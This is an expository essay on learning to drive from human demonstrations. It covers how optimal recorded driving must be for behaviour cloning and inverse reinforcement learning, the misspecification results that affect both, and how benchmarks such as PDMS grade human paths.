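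### Four versions of the assumption

Let Q(s, a) be how well a drive goes on average, by a chosen measure of good driving, if the driver takes action a in situation s. Let p(a | s) be the probability that the driver takes that action. The table lists versions of the assumption from strongest to weakest.

| Version | Condition | A driver who satisfies it | A driver who breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
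| Strict optimality | p(a \| s) is above zero only for actions with the highest Q | Brakes steadily and stops at the line | Brakes half a second late, then harder |
| Random slips | The driver takes the best action, except for a small chance of a random one | Keeps to the lane centre, with a rare twitch of the wheel to either side | Cuts the inside of every bend |
| Better is likelier | If Q(s, a) > Q(s, b), then p(a \| s) ≥ p(b \| s) | Usually leaves a two-second gap, sometimes one second, rarely half a second | Rolls through seven stop signs out of ten |
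| Good on average | Whole drives meet some standard on average | Drives carefully to work but rolls through the same stop sign every day | Reads messages for most of the journey |

"Good on average" is the weakest version because it puts no condition on any particular action. It doesn't strictly follow from "better is likelier", since someone who chose almost at random could be slightly more likely to choose better actions and still drive terribly.

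Chen, Yong and Sun (2025) say in *Restoring Noisy Demonstration for Imitation Learning with Diffusion Models* that most imitation methods assume perfect demonstrations. Their own method needs only the random-slips version of this assumption, in which each recorded state or action has a small chance of containing random noise. It treats the less unusual half of the samples as clean and uses them to repair the rest. This filter may catch a jerk of the wheel, but it has no basis for catching a rolling stop at a junction where most drivers roll. It could also mistake a rare but necessary action, such as an emergency stop, for noise. Chen, Yong and Sun had this worry about robot arms, which spend little time grasping an object but must grasp it to do their job, and they designed the filter to reduce the risk.

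Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Imitating the Imperfect*, allow skill to vary from person to person, and give drivers as an example. They define a person's expertise as the probability that a state-action pair in that person's recordings came from the optimal policy rather than a worse one, whose faults may be systematic. The method estimates everyone's expertise by learning to tell which person produced which pair. On simulated control tasks, it did about as well as methods trained on the optimal pairs alone, even when every demonstrator's expertise was between 0.05 and 0.15. But an expert still has to judge at least one example, because the recordings can show that people behave in two different ways but not which way is better.

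### Optimal by what measure

An action can only be optimal by some measure, and several words that people use in place of "optimal" mean something else. "Expert" describes a person's skill, but a skilled rally driver can still drive down a residential street at 90 km/h. "Typical" describes how common an action is, and driving slightly over the limit is typical on many roads even though it is illegal. "Safe" concerns only risk, so a car that stays in the garage is safe even though it takes no one anywhere.

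The differences matter as soon as someone has to grade a path. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin et al., 2025) describes how trained raters do this for Waymo in unusual situations. Each path starts with 10 points and loses two for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and one for needless braking or inefficiency. Raters can deduct more when several faults occur together. On this scale, a driver who rolls through an empty stop sign loses two points for legality. A driver who stops properly, then hesitates and brakes again for no reason, also loses two. If the deduction for illegality were four points, the hesitant driver would score higher. The law and safety can also conflict with simple rules about the road. *WOD-E2E* notes that a car may reasonably go partly off the road to avoid an emergency, which PDMS penalises heavily.

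The answer also depends on whose interests count. Suppose that rolling through the sign saves three seconds and adds a one-in-a-million chance of hitting a cyclist. Rolling is then optimal for a driver who thinks hitting a cyclist is no worse than losing three million seconds, or about 35 days. The cyclist would presumably consider it worse than that, but the recording is the same whichever valuation is used.

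Even careful human driving falls short by some measures. *DriveDPO* (Shang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists a PDMS of 94.8 for the human drivers recorded in the NAVSIM benchmark. They get full marks for avoiding at-fault collisions and for staying on the road. Almost all of the shortfall comes from progress, where they score 87.5, so by this measure their main fault was driving too slowly.

Whether an action was optimal also depends on what the driver knew. A driver who stops, looks and creeps out past a hedge has decided well, even if the car then hits a cyclist whom nobody could have seen from the line. Overtaking on a blind bend is a bad decision, but it usually ends without a crash, so a good outcome on video is weak evidence of a good decision. An action can also be right for the driver but wrong for a policy that has less information, which is probably one reason the learner in the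 LEAD experiments did better with a more cautious demonstrator.

### What cloning inherits

Behaviour cloning itself involves no assumption about the quality of the driving. A policy trained with cross-entropy learns the drivers' mix of actions, good or bad, and the loss does not include Q.

Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Behavioral Cloning*, begin with the simplest case, in which situations repeat exactly and cloning amounts to counting. They explicitly allow the demonstrator to be erratic and suboptimal. With n recorded drives of H decisions each and S possible situations, they cite a bound under which the copy's expected performance falls short of the demonstrator's by at most something on the order of

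H² · S · log n / n

This gap shrinks towards zero as n grows. The bound does not include the gap between the demonstrator and good driving. Wagenmaker and colleagues add that, without information about the reward, no method can in general do better from the recordings alone.

The assumption of optimality is therefore needed only when someone calls the result good driving. Zhang, Zhu and Ohn-Bar wrote in their SelfD paper that imitation generally needs optimal action labels. That is true for anyone who wants a good driver at the end, but the training procedure runs just as well on bad labels. In the blog post *Autonomy*, Schäfer, whose company comma.ai develops openpilot, assumes without argument that recorded human driving is good driving. The post describes data from millions of miles of people driving as "showing what good driving looks like" and says such data are easy to collect.

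The company's founder, George Hotz, went further, saying that the only proper way to define driving is to observe how drivers drive (Zaleski, 2017, *This Man Wants To Open Source Your Car*). If this is a definition, typical driving is good driving, and drivers have no common faults for a policy to inherit. Observers were already asking whether average drivers would give the software a skewed or even unsafe picture of driving, and Hotz replied that the system would get smarter with more data. More data brings a policy closer to the drivers it copies, but it doesn't improve their driving.

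*End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) lists two resulting limits of imitation: the policy picks up the expert's inaccuracies, and it has difficulty finding strategies that nobody demonstrated. The first limit has an important exception, because a policy that imitates many people can sometimes avoid mistakes that each of them makes.

### When a copy can beat its teachers

Suppose k drivers contribute equally to the recordings in every situation. A policy trained with cross-entropy learns the average of their behaviour:

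π(a | s) = (1/k) · Σ pᵢ(a | s)

If the policy samples its actions from these probabilities, its average score is the average of the drivers' scores. An average can't be higher than its largest member, so the policy can't beat the best driver. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves this for a learner with unlimited data, then shows that the policy can beat the best driver if it always takes the most probable action, because this works as a majority vote.

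Suppose each driver makes a mistake in 20% of cases, independently of the others. A policy that samples from the recorded actions also makes a mistake in 20% of cases. But with plenty of recordings, the right action makes up about 80% of those in every situation, so a policy that takes the most common action makes no mistakes. Even with only five recordings of each situation, the majority is wrong just 6% of the time or so.

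At the stop sign where 70% of drivers roll through, the same rule makes matters worse.

| | Drivers | Copy that samples | Copy that takes the commonest action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent mistakes | 20% | 20% | 0% |
| Rolling through the stop sign | 70% | 70% | 100% |

Learning from recorded drivers depends on whether the right action is the most common one, not on how good the drivers are overall. If drivers make many different mistakes, the right action can be the most common even when only a small share of them take it. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on texts by 100 simulated experts, each of whom knew only 20% of a set of invented facts. The experts' wrong answers were all different, and the model answered over 80% of the questions correctly. Mistakes at a stop sign vary less, since nearly everyone who makes one rolls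 through. Abreu and colleagues warn that people who lack expertise often share the same misconceptions, so a majority vote can't be relied on.

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on records of online chess games. Networks trained on players rated no higher than 1000, or no higher than 1300, reached a rating of around 1500 when they nearly always played the most likely move. A network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players. The stronger players' moves were less varied, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that this left fewer individual errors to cancel out. Playing the most likely move raised the chance of winning by about two percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players mostly play reasonably but blunder at different moments.

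Some driving mistakes vary from driver to driver, and others are shared. A sneeze, a twitch or a moment's inattention happens to different drivers at different places, so a vote across drivers removes its effect. Minimising squared error does something similar for steering, because twitches to the left and right average out. But if everyone cuts a bend by 30 centimetres, the average path does too. The case for copying ordinary motorists is therefore strongest if their mistakes are mostly departures from what drivers usually do.

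A model that imitates several drivers can also outperform each of them if the footage of each situation comes mostly from the drivers who handle it best. Abreu and colleagues call this *skill selection*. They prove that, with two experts, it requires the better expert in a given situation to contribute, on the whole, more examples of it. Drivers from snowy regions probably supply most of the footage of snow. In emergencies the opposite may well be true, because people who follow too closely brake hard more often and so supply more than their share of the examples.

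### One recorded path among many good ones

Even in the strict sense, a recorded action is optimal if no available action was better, so other actions may have been just as good. Training on a single recorded path adds the assumption that every other path is worse, and that paths get worse the farther they are from the recorded one.

Suppose a driver brakes hard behind a lorry and stops 1.5 metres short of it. A planned path that ends two metres further on hits the lorry, while one that ends two metres earlier leaves a comfortable gap. The squared error at the end point is 4 for both. Shang and colleagues use emergency braking to illustrate this problem, and add that when a car overtakes, a path very close to the human's can still leave the lane or cause a collision. A path that is 30 centimetres from the driver's and clips a cyclist has a squared error of 0.09, while a path that passes safely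 in the next lane, 3.5 metres away, has a squared error of about 12.

A driver usually has many acceptable paths to choose from. Rao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration*, bent recorded paths into smooth variations and simulated each one against the recorded traffic. They kept those that scored at least 95 out of 100, received full marks for safety and comfort, and differed from every other path they kept by at least 25 centimetres on average. With a limit of 32 per scene, they found 2.61 million such paths in 95,998 scenes, or about 27 each. Some of these differ only slightly, and the recorded traffic couldn't react to any of them, so the figure isn't a count of distinct choices, but it does show that a single recording covers little of the acceptable range.

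This helps explain why distance from the recorded path is a poor measure of quality. Among 19 entries to Waymo's benchmark, *WOD-E2E* found only a mild link between this distance and a score based on the raters' grades. WayNet was among the closest entries to the recorded paths but scored well below most of the others. The raters' score has a similar but milder weakness, because it compares each plan with three graded paths and gives the minimum score to a sensible plan that resembles none of them.

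This problem is smaller for a policy that learns probabilities over several paths, because drivers in similar scenes provide different targets. But a safe path that no driver took still counts as an error.

### Good enough to start from

The best defence of imitation doesn't require the demonstrations to be optimal. On this view, cloning only has to produce a reasonable starting point for later training to improve. A policy that makes a full stop at 30% of stop signs drives poorly, but it has a 97% chance of making at least one full stop in ten attempts. Rewarding that stop can then make full stops more likely. If the policy stopped only once in 10,000 attempts, it would have about a 0.1% chance of stopping at least once in ten.

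Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, develop this argument for language models. *Coverage* measures whether a model gives good responses enough probability for repeated sampling to find them. They prove that drawing many responses and keeping the best succeeds if and only if coverage is good. They also say good coverage is unlikely unless the training data contain good responses reasonably often. In the experiments of *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), models that initially gave the desired behaviour almost no probability completely failed to learn it when rewarded only for producing it.

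This assumes less about motorists than any version in the table. They needn't be good on average, as long as some of them do the right thing often enough in each situation. That is plausible for stop signs but less plausible for rare hazards, and Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that plain cloning can lose good actions even when the demonstrator takes them. If drivers take some action 10% of the time and there are ten recordings of the situation, the chance that none of them includes it is 35%. A policy that exactly copies the recorded frequencies will then never take that action. Their remedy spreads the probability more widely where recordings are scarce.

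The defence also conflicts with the majority vote. A policy that always takes the most common action never comes to a full stop at the sign, so later training has no full stops to reward. To improve the policy, developers have to let it sample its actions, at least while it practises in simulation, and sampling brings back the mistakes of individual drivers.

If demonstrations are not assumed to be optimal, something other than the recordings must determine which actions are good. This gives up part of the appeal of copying, which is that it needs no reward. Faust, White and colleagues at Waymo accepted this trade-off after training a policy on more than 100,000 miles of city driving. In *Imitation Is Not Enough*, they report that imitation can do well in easy situations that the demonstrations cover well, but often falls short on safety and reliability. They found that adding simple rewards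 improved both substantially.

The reward also has to measure something other than resemblance to the driver. *DriveMLP* (2026) trains a policy by reinforcement learning in simulation, but the reward is highest when the car is exactly where the human's car was at that moment, and falls with distance from that point. A simulated drive ends early if the car leaves the road, hits something or strays too far from the recorded path. The policy learns to correct its own errors, which helps with premise 3, but if the driver rolled through the stop sign, the policy is still rewarded for doing the same.

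Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, train a driving policy mainly through practice in simulation, with a basic reward for reaching its destination safely. Policies trained only this way can drive effectively but develop conventions that don't match how people drive, so the training also uses 30 minutes of human driving to keep the policy close to human habits. For this purpose, the human drivers have to be representative of the people the car will meet, but they don't have to be optimal.

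## Inferring what a driver wants from how they drive

A driver who brakes half a second late at a stop sign, and then has to brake harder, probably wanted to stop smoothly. Behaviour cloning copies the late braking. *Inverse reinforcement learning* instead estimates the reward the driver was pursuing, such as a mix of a short journey, a comfortable ride and no collisions. Planning software can then search for the driving that maximises that reward, so if the estimate is right, the car stops smoothly, as the driver intended.

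*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) recommends learning a reward when a machine has to outperform people, work in new surroundings, or have aims that people can inspect. For example, a driver who wants to leave cyclists plenty of room still wants to on ice, but has to use the pedals differently than on a dry road.

Some developers infer a reward only to imitate the driver more closely. Skalse and Abate (2023) point out in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a false reward is acceptable for this purpose as long as it helps the policy learn. Developers need the true reward if the car is meant to drive better than the driver, because it will depart from the recorded driving wherever doing so earns more reward.

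### From actions to rewards

The calculation requires a model of the road and a model of the driver. The model of the road gives T(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in situation s leads to situation s′. For any candidate reward R, the value of an action is then

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · Σ T(s′ | s, a) · max Q(s′, a′)

The sum runs over the possible next situations, and the maximum over the actions a′ available in each. Q is the immediate reward plus the value of carrying on as well as possible from wherever the action leads. The discount rate γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Q here uses the driver's own reward rather than the outside standard of good driving used in the previous section.

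The model of the driver specifies how Q turns into behaviour. Under strict optimality, a single twitch of the wheel would rule out every sensible reward. Many researchers therefore use the *softmax* model, also known as Boltzmann rationality:

P(a | s, R) = exp(β · Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β · Q(s, b))

The sum runs over all available actions b. At β = 0 the driver chooses at random, and as β rises the driver gets closer to strict optimality. The formula makes the "better is likelier" assumption precise. Unlike behaviour cloning, inverse reinforcement learning needs an assumption of this kind.

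Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each candidate reward after n recorded actions:

P(R | recordings) ∝ P(R) · P(a₁ | s₁, R) · … · P(aₙ | sₙ, R)

P(R) is the prior, the probability of the reward R before anyone looks at the recordings. Cross-entropy training also maximises the probability of the recorded actions, but a cloned network can fit any pattern of behaviour. For a given β, each reward implies only one pattern, so the actions are evidence about the reward.

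### A half-hidden cyclist

Suppose a driver passes a cyclist, half hidden behind parked cars, without slowing. Slowing costs any driver 1 unit of time and effort. An indifferent driver gets nothing in return, and a caring driver values the cyclist's safety at 3 units. Passing at speed is therefore 1 unit better than slowing for the indifferent driver and 2 units worse for the caring one. With β = 1, the softmax model gives

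P(no slowing | caring) = 1 / (1 + e²) ≈ 0.12

P(no slowing | indifferent) = 1 / (1 + e⁻¹) ≈ 0.73

If both kinds of driver were equally likely beforehand, the probability that this one is indifferent is now 0.73 / (0.73 + 0.12), or 86%.

This calculation assumes that the driver saw the cyclist. Suppose instead that a caring driver fails to see half of such cyclists and, in those cases, drives like an indifferent one. The chance that a caring driver doesn't slow is then ½ · 0.12 + ½ · 0.73, or about 0.43, and the probability of indifference rises only to 63%.

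The difference between 86% and 63% can change what the car does. Slowing down gains 2 units if the driver cares and loses 1 if not. If the probability that the driver doesn't care is 86%, the average value of slowing is 0.14 · 2 − 0.86 · 1 = −0.58, so a car pursuing the inferred reward passes the cyclist at speed. If the probability is 63%, the average is +0.11, and the car slows down.

More recordings won't correct the mistake. A caring driver who fails to notice half the cyclists passes about 43% of them without slowing. An algorithm that doesn't account for unnoticed cyclists predicts a rate of 12% for a caring driver and 73% for an indifferent one, and any rate above about 40% fits indifference better. With enough recordings, the algorithm will assign a probability close to 1 that this caring driver is indifferent.

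### Information, biases and long-term plans

The cyclist example is a case of *misspecification*, which means using a model that can't describe how the demonstrator chooses. Steinhardt and Evans discuss several other forms of it.

An algorithm can infer the wrong preferences if it makes wrong assumptions about what the driver knows. Suppose a driver turns into a street closed for roadworks and reverses out again. If the algorithm assumes the driver knew about the closure, it will infer that they wanted to enter the street and reverse out. Errors also arise when the driver knows more than the algorithm assumes. If a driver brakes for a motorcycle in the mirror, an algorithm that has only the forward view will infer that the driver likes braking.

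Biases cause a different kind of error. Steinhardt and Evans simulate a woman, Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task. Working for a day lowers her utility by 1 unit, waiting doesn't lower it, and finishing brings a reward that shrinks very slightly with each day of delay. The algorithm has to infer the size of that reward. A fully rational person would either do the work on day one or never do it, but Alice waits until day nine.

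The first of two models assumed that Alice was optimal apart from softmax noise. After she had waited six days, it assigned a very high probability to finishing being worth less to her than the effort it would take. When she finished on the last day, the model attributed the whole sequence to noise, and its estimate of the reward ended up not much higher than before it had any observations. The second model also allowed for *hyperbolic discounting*, a tendency to give extra weight to immediate burdens and rewards. It never assigned a high probability to Alice not caring about finishing. A driver who plans every evening to leave earlier, then leaves late and speeds to work, could mislead the first kind of model in much the same way.

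Long-term plans make it hard to infer what a driver wants, because a wrong explanation can predict behaviour almost as well as the right one. If someone spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve something important on day 100, an algorithm that models them as enjoying boring tasks predicts correctly 99% of the time. An algorithm that includes the plan but gets a few details wrong may well predict less accurately. Similarly, if a learner practises hill starts all afternoon before a driving test, an algorithm could wrongly infer that the learner enjoys them.

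Steinhardt and Evans consider it a reasonable objection that a correct understanding of the plan would also predict finer details, such as which hills the learner chooses. But they note that in the past, language models that treated a sentence as a simple chain of words predicted text better than models built on grammatical theory. They suggest giving extra weight to the predictions that depend most on the reward.

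Dashcam collections make plans even harder to infer, because they mostly consist of short clips from many people. If 30% of the clips at a stop sign show a full stop, perhaps 30% of drivers always stop there, or perhaps every driver stops 30% of the time. The first explanation implies two groups with different rewards (or habits), and the second implies that everyone mildly prefers rolling through. Distinguishing between them requires repeated recordings of the same drivers.

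### When the driver misjudges the car

Suppose a driver approaches a stop sign at 50 km/h on ice and starts braking 40 metres from the line, as they would on a dry road. The ice limits deceleration to 1 metre per second squared, so the car crosses the line at about 38 km/h. An algorithm that assumes the driver knew about the ice will infer that the driver didn't mind running the stop sign.

In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) attribute such actions to false beliefs about the *dynamics*, or how actions change the situation. They replace the true T in the formula for Q with the transition probabilities the person believes, and assume the person acts nearly optimally given those beliefs. They first observe the person on tasks whose reward is already known and search for the beliefs that make the person's actions most probable. They then hold those beliefs fixed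 while inferring the reward in new tasks.

Watching a driver do one known task isn't enough to infer how they believe the car responds. If the only task is to reach a certain parking space, the belief that every movement of the wheel leads straight into the space explains whatever the driver does. Reddy and colleagues prevent this by using several tasks, or by requiring that the outcome the driver expects from an action be one that some real action could produce. They also assume that the driver's beliefs don't change, which suits a practised driver on familiar roads better than someone driving on ice for the first time.

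In simulated navigation tasks, their method recovered rewards from misguided demonstrations on which standard inverse reinforcement learning failed. They also tested it on 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing game. The inferred beliefs about the game's physics explained the players' actions better than the real physics did. A program could then work out where a player was trying to go and help the spacecraft get there. This is good evidence that we can infer what real people were aiming for from their mistakes, but the researchers knew the rewards in the training tasks, and nobody has that information for a stranger's dashcam video.

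### Several explanations for the same driving

Armstrong and Mindermann show that the difficulty is more general than any list of biases. They model a person as a reward R and a *planner* p, the process, with all its faults, that turns the reward into a policy. An algorithm can observe the policy p(R), but not p or R separately. They prove that for every policy and every reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy, so behaviour alone can't rule out any reward.

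Take a driver who rolls through the stop sign every day. Each of these explanations predicts exactly the same recordings.

| What the driver wants | How the driver chooses |
|---|---|
| To save a few seconds | Competently |
| To stop at every stop sign | Badly, out of habit |
| Nothing in particular | By a fixed routine that no reward would change |
| To make exactly the movements in the recording | By taking whatever pays most at that moment |
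| The exact opposite of the first driver | By always choosing the worst action for that aim |

When many explanations fit the same data, scientists usually choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the planner and the reward. Any explanation of the driving has to contain enough information to reproduce the policy, so none can be much shorter than the policy. The third and fourth rows in the table add only a line or two to the policy, which puts them among the simplest explanations available. The last row adds two minus signs to an ordinary explanation, so it is barely more complex than that explanation.

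They also argue, without proving it, that the explanation most people would accept is longer than these, because it has to specify how strong each human bias is and when it operates. Even without this conjecture, choosing the simplest explanation can't distinguish a reward from its opposite. Watching the driver in more places doesn't help, because their theorem already assumes that the algorithm has the driver's action for every situation.

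People often agree when they judge each other's aims and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour, which the observations alone don't supply. Some of these are easy to accept for driving, such as the assumption that motorists don't want to crash. But that assumption doesn't settle which of the first two rows is right, and a better version of this driver would roll through the sign more smoothly under one and stop under the other.

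### Harmless and harmful errors

If some model of the driver is unavoidable and no model is exact, it matters how accurate the model has to be. Skalse and Abate found that some errors are harmless for a learner with unlimited recordings. For example, a learner that uses the softmax model with the wrong β still recovers a reward that ranks every policy correctly. If a driver slows for cyclists 88% of the time, β = 1 implies that slowing is 2 units better than not slowing, and β = 2 implies that it is 1 unit better. All the other differences are halved too.

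Unlike the strict optimality model, which allows for no errors, the softmax model also recovers the optimal policy for any demonstrator who takes every action at least occasionally and the best one most often. This includes a wide range of clumsy drivers, but not someone who would rather stop at a stop sign and rolls through 70% of the time out of habit, because that driver's most common action is the wrong one.

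Neither model guarantees that the inferred reward has the right optimal policy if the assumed discount rate or dynamics are even slightly wrong. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, where they rank all policies identically, to 1, where they rank them in opposite order. Unrelated rewards are about 0.5 apart. The paper proves that an arbitrarily small error in either the discount rate or the dynamics removes any guarantee of a distance below 0.5. Skalse and Abate had presumed in 2023 that a small error of this kind would still give a similar reward.

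A driver at an amber light illustrates their argument about the discount rate. Suppose the driver's reward includes a bonus of 990 for entering the junction and a penalty of 1,000 one step later, whatever the driver does next. If the driver discounts by 0.99 per step, the penalty is worth 990 when the driver decides, so the two cancel and don't affect the driving. No recording can then show whether they are part of the driver's reward. But if the car's planner discounts by 0.98, the penalty is worth only 980, and the car gains 10 units by entering. With a large enough bonus and penalty in the same proportion, this gain would outweigh everything else the driver cares about. Estimates of how steeply people discount the future vary by far more than the 0.01 difference in this example.

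Errors about the dynamics have a similar effect. Skalse and Abate describe a slippery grid on which a move to the right goes straight right, diagonally up or diagonally down with equal probability. One reward function could give 1 for each outcome, and another could give −1 for going straight and 2 for each diagonal. Both give 1 on average, so they lead to the same behaviour on the slippery grid. On a grid with good grip, where the move always goes straight, the first gives 1 for the move and the second gives −1.

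A small error in the observed behaviour can distort the inference even more. With β = 1, a driver who values slowing at +0.01 slows 50.25% of the time, and one who values it at −0.01 slows 49.75% of the time. An error of half a percentage point is therefore enough to confuse two drivers with opposite preferences. Skalse and Abate prove that limiting the search to rewards of a fixed overall size doesn't remove the problem.

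These are worst-case results, and the rewards in them are contrived. A developer could exclude the 990-unit bonus by only considering rewards made up of collisions, journey time, comfort and traffic violations. Skalse and Abate accept that such limits may avoid some of their negative results, but the true reward then has to fall within those limits. If the list leaves out something the driver cares about, such as not splashing pedestrians, the algorithm has to attribute the resulting behaviour to something else.

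### Learning the bias from data

Several researchers have tried to replace the assumption of optimality with something more accurate. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to act as the planner, so that it could learn from the data how the demonstrator falls short of optimal. Because of the impossibility theorem, they still had to assume some things, including that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks. They admit this is a strong assumption, because people may well have different biases in different kinds of task. They also assumed either that the demonstrator is close to optimal or that the rewards in some of the tasks are known.

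The demonstrators were programs with built-in biases, such as shortsightedness or overconfidence, moving around small grids. Shah and colleagues measured how much of the available reward a perfect planner would earn if it optimized the inferred reward. Averaged over all the demonstrators, the planner earned 67% when the algorithm assumed strict optimality, 80% when it assumed softmax, and 90% when it learned how the demonstrators planned from tasks with known rewards.

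Learning the bias helped, but the neural network was a poor planner. For an optimal demonstrator, an exact model yielded 98.1% of the available reward, compared with about 87% and 86% for the two versions with a learned planner. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning the bias. Better neural planners would presumably reduce the loss.

In another test, they made neither assumption. They removed the step that starts the planner near optimality and had the algorithm learn the planner and the rewards together from scratch. The inferred rewards then yielded only 2.6% of the available reward. Yet for an optimal demonstrator, this version predicted actions in new grids better than any other, with 72% accuracy against 64% for the same algorithm with the starting step. Accurate predictions of what someone does are therefore weak evidence that an algorithm has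 found what they want.

For driving, tasks with known rewards could come from a test track where drivers follow instructions, such as to stop as close to a line as they can. Applying the findings to ordinary dashcam footage would mean assuming that drivers show the same faults when nobody has told them what to aim for.

### Modelling a known bias

If researchers already know the bias, they can write it into the model of the driver. In *Human irrationality* (2021), Chan, Critch and Dragan did this by changing one part of the formula for Q at a time. For example, a lower discount factor makes a simulated person shortsighted, and distorted transition probabilities make one too optimistic. They then compared inferences from the right model with inferences from the softmax model, which treats a biased person as merely noisy. The softmax inferences were often worse than ignoring the behaviour and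 keeping the prior.

They also found that a bias can make behaviour more informative about the reward if the model includes that bias. They simulated a merging task with four possible rewards, which differed in how much the driver valued speed. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars whatever the reward, so observing this driver left the algorithm almost as uncertain as before, with a perplexity of 3.99 out of a possible 4. A driver who planned only three steps ahead merged if speed mattered little, but went off the road to overtake if it mattered a lot. Observing this driver reduced the perplexity to 1.99, roughly equivalent to ruling out half the possible rewards.

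The model of the bias doesn't have to be perfect. In many cases, modeling the right type of bias with the wrong strength gave much better results than the softmax model. Even modeling the wrong kind of shortsightedness worked better than modeling none. But Chan and colleagues say that benefiting from a bias, rather than just limiting its damage, requires a precise model. The approach also requires knowing which biases a driver has, and real drivers have a mixture of them.

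Chan and colleagues used only simulated people because nobody can look up a real person's reward to check the inferred one. Developers who apply any of these methods to drivers will have the same problem.

### Evidence beyond the driving

Skalse and Abate suggest combining inverse reinforcement learning with other kinds of data. One possible source is a camera facing the driver. If it shows that the driver looked straight at the cyclist and still didn't slow, the probability of indifference returns to 86%. If the driver never looked, either kind of driver would have done the same thing, so the probability stays at 50%. This assumes that drivers notice the cyclists they look at, which isn't always true. Most dashcam footage also doesn't show the driver.

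Armstrong and Mindermann consider more direct evidence, the person's thought process. In their example, Alice calls a bet in a poker game against Bob. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want Bob to like her and have judged from his confidence that he will win. Different steps would lead to the same call. Using those steps as evidence requires knowing what each one represents, which is far harder for a brain than for a computer program.

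Developers could also ask drivers whether they slow down for cyclists. Suppose 95% of caring drivers and 60% of indifferent ones say they always do. If the driver in the example says so, the probability of indifference falls from 63% to 52%. The answer helps only a little, because many indifferent drivers would give it too. People's reports of their own values can also change with details as trivial as question order, according to research that Armstrong and Mindermann cite. A developer who relies on stated preferences therefore has to assume that one way of asking gets the true answer.

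## Evidence on how good the recorded driving is

Researchers can also test premise 4 without working out what drivers want, by checking recorded driving against an outside standard, such as crashes, traffic law, an automatic score or the judgement of trained raters. Each catches some faults and misses others, and the same drivers can look very different depending on the standard.

### Faults on the road

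Crashes are the most obvious sign of bad driving, but they are too rare to be much help in judging a particular action. Suppose rolling through a stop sign carries a one-in-a-million chance of hitting a cyclist. Someone who does it once a day for ten years, or about 3,650 times, has about a 0.4% chance of hitting one, so nearly all such drivers would have no such crash on their record.

Crash rates are more useful for comparing whole populations, such as human drivers and a driverless service on the same streets. Even then, a lower rate for the service wouldn't show that the typical recorded action is wrong. The human rate includes crashes by drunk, exhausted and newly qualified drivers, and a fairly small group could account for much of it. A policy that always takes the most common action would copy little of what that group does differently.

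Speeding, short following distances, phone use and incomplete stops are common, so a modest amount of footage is enough to measure how often most of them occur. Incomplete stops and short gaps (in seconds) to the car in front can be measured even in web video of unknown scale. Speeding is harder to measure because it requires the true speed. A road-facing camera can't show a phone in the driver's hand, only the late braking that may result.

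Tang, Kan and colleagues (2025), in *Plan-R1*, checked the training scenes of nuPlan, a collection of recorded drives used for several benchmarks in this field. They found speeding in more than 10% of the scenes, as well as some uncomfortable manoeuvres and critically short times to collision. *CarPlanner* (2025) describes the people who recorded nuPlan's 1,500 hours as "human expert drivers", and ordinary motorists presumably speed at least as often. The 10% figure doesn't measure how far over the limit the drivers were, or settle whether a policy should copy a fault that most drivers share.

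### Which driving gets recorded

Both figures and policies depend on whose driving is collected. Drivers mostly share dashcam clips online because the clips show something eventful. Suppose a driver crashes once in 10,000 drives and posts the clip half the time, but posts only one in 1,000 uneventful drives. Crashes then make up 0.01% of the drives but about 5% of the posted clips.

The person filming didn't necessarily drive badly, since someone else in the picture is often at fault. But the clips will contain far more emergency reactions than normal driving does, and using them to estimate how often people crash would overestimate the rate by a factor of several hundred. People who post whole drives may have the opposite bias, because they know that others will watch.

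Tang and colleagues note that expert recordings rarely include collisions or driving off the road, so a policy trained on them has almost no examples of what to avoid. Some company logs also mix manual and autonomous driving, including the rare-event recordings that Xu and colleagues at Waymo selected for WOD-E2E. A policy that copies those paths is sometimes copying Waymo's software.

### How PDMS grades a path

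Most published measurements of recorded driving come from automatic scores, which researchers designed for planners and also apply to the human for comparison. The most common is PDMS, from *NAVSIM* (2024). It takes a planned path of four seconds and simulates a car following it, in steps of a tenth of a second, while everyone else repeats their recorded movements. The score on the 0 to 100 scale is

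PDMS = 100 · NC · DAC · (5 · EP + 5 · TTC + 2 · C) / 12

Each component lies between 0 and 1:

- **NC** (no at-fault collision) is 0 if the car hits another road user, 0.5 if it hits a static object, and otherwise 1. Some collisions don't count, such as being hit while standing still.
- **DAC** (drivable area compliance) is 0 if the car leaves the road.
- **EP** (ego progress) is the distance covered along the route, as a share of the distance that a rule-based planner called PDM-Closed could safely cover.
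- **TTC** (time to collision) is 0 if the car at any point comes too close to a collision, assuming that it holds its speed and direction.
- **C** (comfort) depends on whether acceleration and jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, stay within set limits.

Because the first two terms multiply everything else, a car that hits a pedestrian scores 0 however smoothly it was driving.

The recorded human drivers score 94.8 on the standard test set. Under the formula, they lose 12.5 · 5/12, or 5.2 points, because they get 87.5% for progress, which has a weight of 5 out of 12. After rounding, this is the whole shortfall, since they get 99.9% for comfort and full marks for everything else.

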